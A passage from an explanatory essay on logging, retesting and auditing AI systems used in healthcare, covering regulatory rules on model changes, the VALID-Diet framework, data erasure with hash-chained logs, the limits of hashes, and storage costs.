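*Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that manufacturers had reported retraining on new data for fewer than 2% of FDA-approved AI devices, and new functions or marketing claims for nearly a quarter. The more recent figure of 44.9% from Li and colleagues covers only radiology devices and includes software updates that need not involve retraining, so it doesn't show that retraining has become common. Neither figure includes changes to prompts or documents.

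Wu and colleagues also tested models that detect collapsed lungs, scoring them by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' scores fell by as much as 0.18 at new hospitals. Retraining on a new hospital's data raised scores there by up to 0.23 but made performance at the original hospital significantly worse. If manufacturers responded by giving each hospital its own version, a device's name and approval number would identify the model in use even less precisely than they do now.

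This table gives the answers for both changes, because neither jurisdiction's rules distinguish between replacing a guideline and rewording a prompt.

| | Must someone record it? | Must someone reassess the system? | Must someone report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk system | Yes, if the provider makes the change and it is relevant | Only if the change is unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | Not the change itself, only a serious incident |
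| US, medical device | Yes, the manufacturer | Yes, although a full review by the FDA depends on the likely effect and on any authorised plan | Only in a new submission, or after a reportable injury or malfunction |
| US, exempt software | Not for the FDA | Not for the FDA | Not to the FDA |

### A proposal that names the corpus and the prompt

*From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition* (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) proposes much more specific rules for AI that gives dietary advice. Under its framework, VALID-Diet, developers first define the system's use and risks. They then test its nutritional accuracy, next its safety and fit with each person's needs, and finally how well it works in practice.

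Developers should repeat the affected stages if they change any of the following:

- the model or prompt policy
- clinical guidance, or the equations that set nutritional targets
- the source of data on what foods contain
- the retrieval corpus, or the way the system searches it
- safety rules, workflow, or how independently the system acts
- the people it serves

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers should repeat the whole process if a change alters the system's risks or its clinical decision logic. A new guideline would therefore require new tests, as would a reworded prompt that changed the underlying policy. They also suggest that developers should stop if nobody can reconstruct the system they tested.

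They allow a partial retest only when a change is isolated and cannot alter clinical decisions. This rule is sensible but hard to apply to a retrieval system. A pharmacist could honestly have described the infusion sheet as an isolated addition. It would be safer to assume that every document added to a corpus can affect other answers until tests show otherwise.

Testing that often would be expensive. Even checking nutritional accuracy takes repeated sessions and at least one full menu cycle. A hospital that updates its guidelines every week would have to automate most of the work and save expert review for larger changes.

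VALID-Diet is not a regulatory standard or a consensus guideline, and nobody has yet calibrated its thresholds. Xu and colleagues applied it retrospectively to a published system that had generated 1,000 smoothie recipes, 80.1% of which met that study's nutritional criteria. They concluded that the system had not passed the accuracy stage, because nobody had independently verified its nutritional targets or its arithmetic. They didn't follow the system through any updates, so they didn't test whether VALID-Diet's triggers for retesting work.

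### Erasing personal data

An event record often contains details about a patient, such as a doctor's question about them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may not keep personal data longer than they need it, and people can ask them to erase it. There are exceptions, including for data that an organisation is legally required to keep. The AI Act leaves these rules in place, so a hospital can't treat the six-month minimum for logs as permission to keep everything indefinitely.

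The simplest remedy is to store records about the system separately from records about patients. Manifests, ledgers and shared guidelines normally contain no patient data, so the hospital can keep them after deleting the text of a doctor's question. It would still know that manifest b94a was in use, but it couldn't replay the request or find out whether the doctor had mentioned the patient's kidneys.

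Erasing an old entry from an append-only log breaks the chain of hashes. To avoid this, the hospital can encrypt each patient's entries with a separate key and compute the chain from the encrypted text. Destroying a patient's key then leaves the chain intact but makes that patient's entries permanently unreadable, even if an investigation later needs them.

Replacing a patient's number with its hash is not enough to hide the patient's identity. If the numbers have ten digits, a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try all 10 billion possibilities in ten seconds and find the patient. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but then only someone with the key can check whether a number matches a hash.

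### Why a hash cannot restore a document

Hashes are still useful for documents that a hospital can't keep. Suppose a hospital records the hash of a guideline in March, then downloads the guideline again in June and gets a different hash. If the March record is genuine, this proves that the file has changed, but it doesn't show what the March version contained.

No improvement in computers will solve this. A document of 5,000 characters takes up about 40,000 bits, while a common type of hash, SHA-256, has only 256. There are 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible files of that length and 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so on average

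2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ / 2²⁵⁶ = 2³⁹⁷⁴⁴

files share each hash. The hash alone can't show which of them was the guideline.

A hash lets an investigator check a good guess about what the old file said. If a pharmacist finds an old copy in an email, its hash can confirm that it is the March version. If the investigator knows every word of the file except for a dose between 1 and 1,000 milligrams, software can try all 1,000 possibilities almost instantly. The same kind of search can reveal a patient's number, but it can't recover whole missing paragraphs.

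### Licensed documents

A hospital's subscription may let staff read a journal without letting the hospital keep copies after the contract ends. An exception in EU copyright law allows copying for text and data mining, but outside scientific research, organisations can keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. It is unclear whether the exception would cover an old index that a hospital keeps only for investigations.

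If the hospital has to delete an article, it can keep the article's identifier, its version, the date and a hash of each passage. An investigator can then obtain the article again and use the hashes to check that the text is the same. If the publisher has since corrected the article, the hashes won't match and the old text may be unavailable. The hospital could negotiate an agreement that the publisher will keep every version and show them to investigators, but the hospital would then depend on the publisher's records.

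It could also delete the text but keep the vectors. An investigator could then rerun the search and see where a passage ranked, but could not read the passage or give it to the model. Keeping the vectors might still breach some licences, because software can sometimes recover parts of a text from its vector.

### Secret prompts and models

Companies keep prompts, filters and weights secret because these could help competitors or attackers. A provider can still publish a hash of its system prompt on the day it takes effect, keep the original, and show it to a regulator after an incident. The regulator can use the hash to confirm that nobody has rewritten the prompt since. Everyone else has to trust the regulator, because a hash doesn't let outsiders run the system or look for causes that the regulator missed.

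A recent study illustrates how much readers lose when they can't see prompts and answers. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) tested the model GLM-5.2 on 60 cases based on complaints to a US consumer finance agency. Each case had four versions, one each with baseline, compressed, incomplete and contradictory evidence. For each version, the model made a decision, audited it, and then handled the case again in an escalation stage, so the plan required 60 × 4 × 3 = 720 calls.

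Rahman's published materials let readers check the counts, definitions and statistical comparisons. They exclude the raw prompts, responses and complaint records, so exact replay is impossible, as Rahman acknowledges. Without the raw responses, readers can't easily tell why only 51% of the decisions were in the required format with the baseline evidence, compared with 85% when the evidence was compressed. One possible reason is that fuller evidence led to longer answers, which a length limit then cut off. Someone with the raw responses could probably test that explanation in minutes.

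### Security and storage

A complete log is likely to attract attackers because a single breach could expose patients' details, doctors' habits, and the wording of filters that an attacker wants to evade. Noori and colleagues call for the same safeguards that protect personal health records, including access based on a person's job and a log of who has used the system. Strict access controls can slow an investigation, as they did in 2025 when Anthropic's engineers were looking for the causes of Claude's problems. A hospital can decide in advance who may open a record after an incident.

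Noori and colleagues also suggest storing references to clinical data instead of the data itself, so that the answers doctors rely on stay in the patient's health record. A stolen event log would then expose less, but the log has the same weakness as the pointers in the Bern pilot. For comparisons between hospitals, they recommend removing patients' identities or using methods that analyse data without moving it. An investigator could use such methods to find that errors rose at 20 hospitals after the same model update, but still couldn't open an individual case.

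Text takes much less storage than images. Suppose the hospital's index has 10,000 passages, each with a vector of 1,024 four-byte numbers. The vectors would take up about 41 megabytes, so keeping a new copy every week for ten years would require about 21 gigabytes. A CT scan of 500 images, at half a megabyte each, takes up 250 megabytes, so logging a second copy of 100,000 scans a year would require 25 terabytes annually. MedLog therefore allows a record to contain an identifier for a large input instead of the input itself, which works as long as the hospital keeps the original scan.

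Noori and colleagues propose saving more space by keeping detailed records for a short time and summaries for much longer. The summaries can be used to answer only the questions their writers anticipated. A yearly error rate, for example, would not show a rise like hospital A's. The hospital can easily avoid this problem by writing a separate summary for each manifest hash before it deletes the detailed records.
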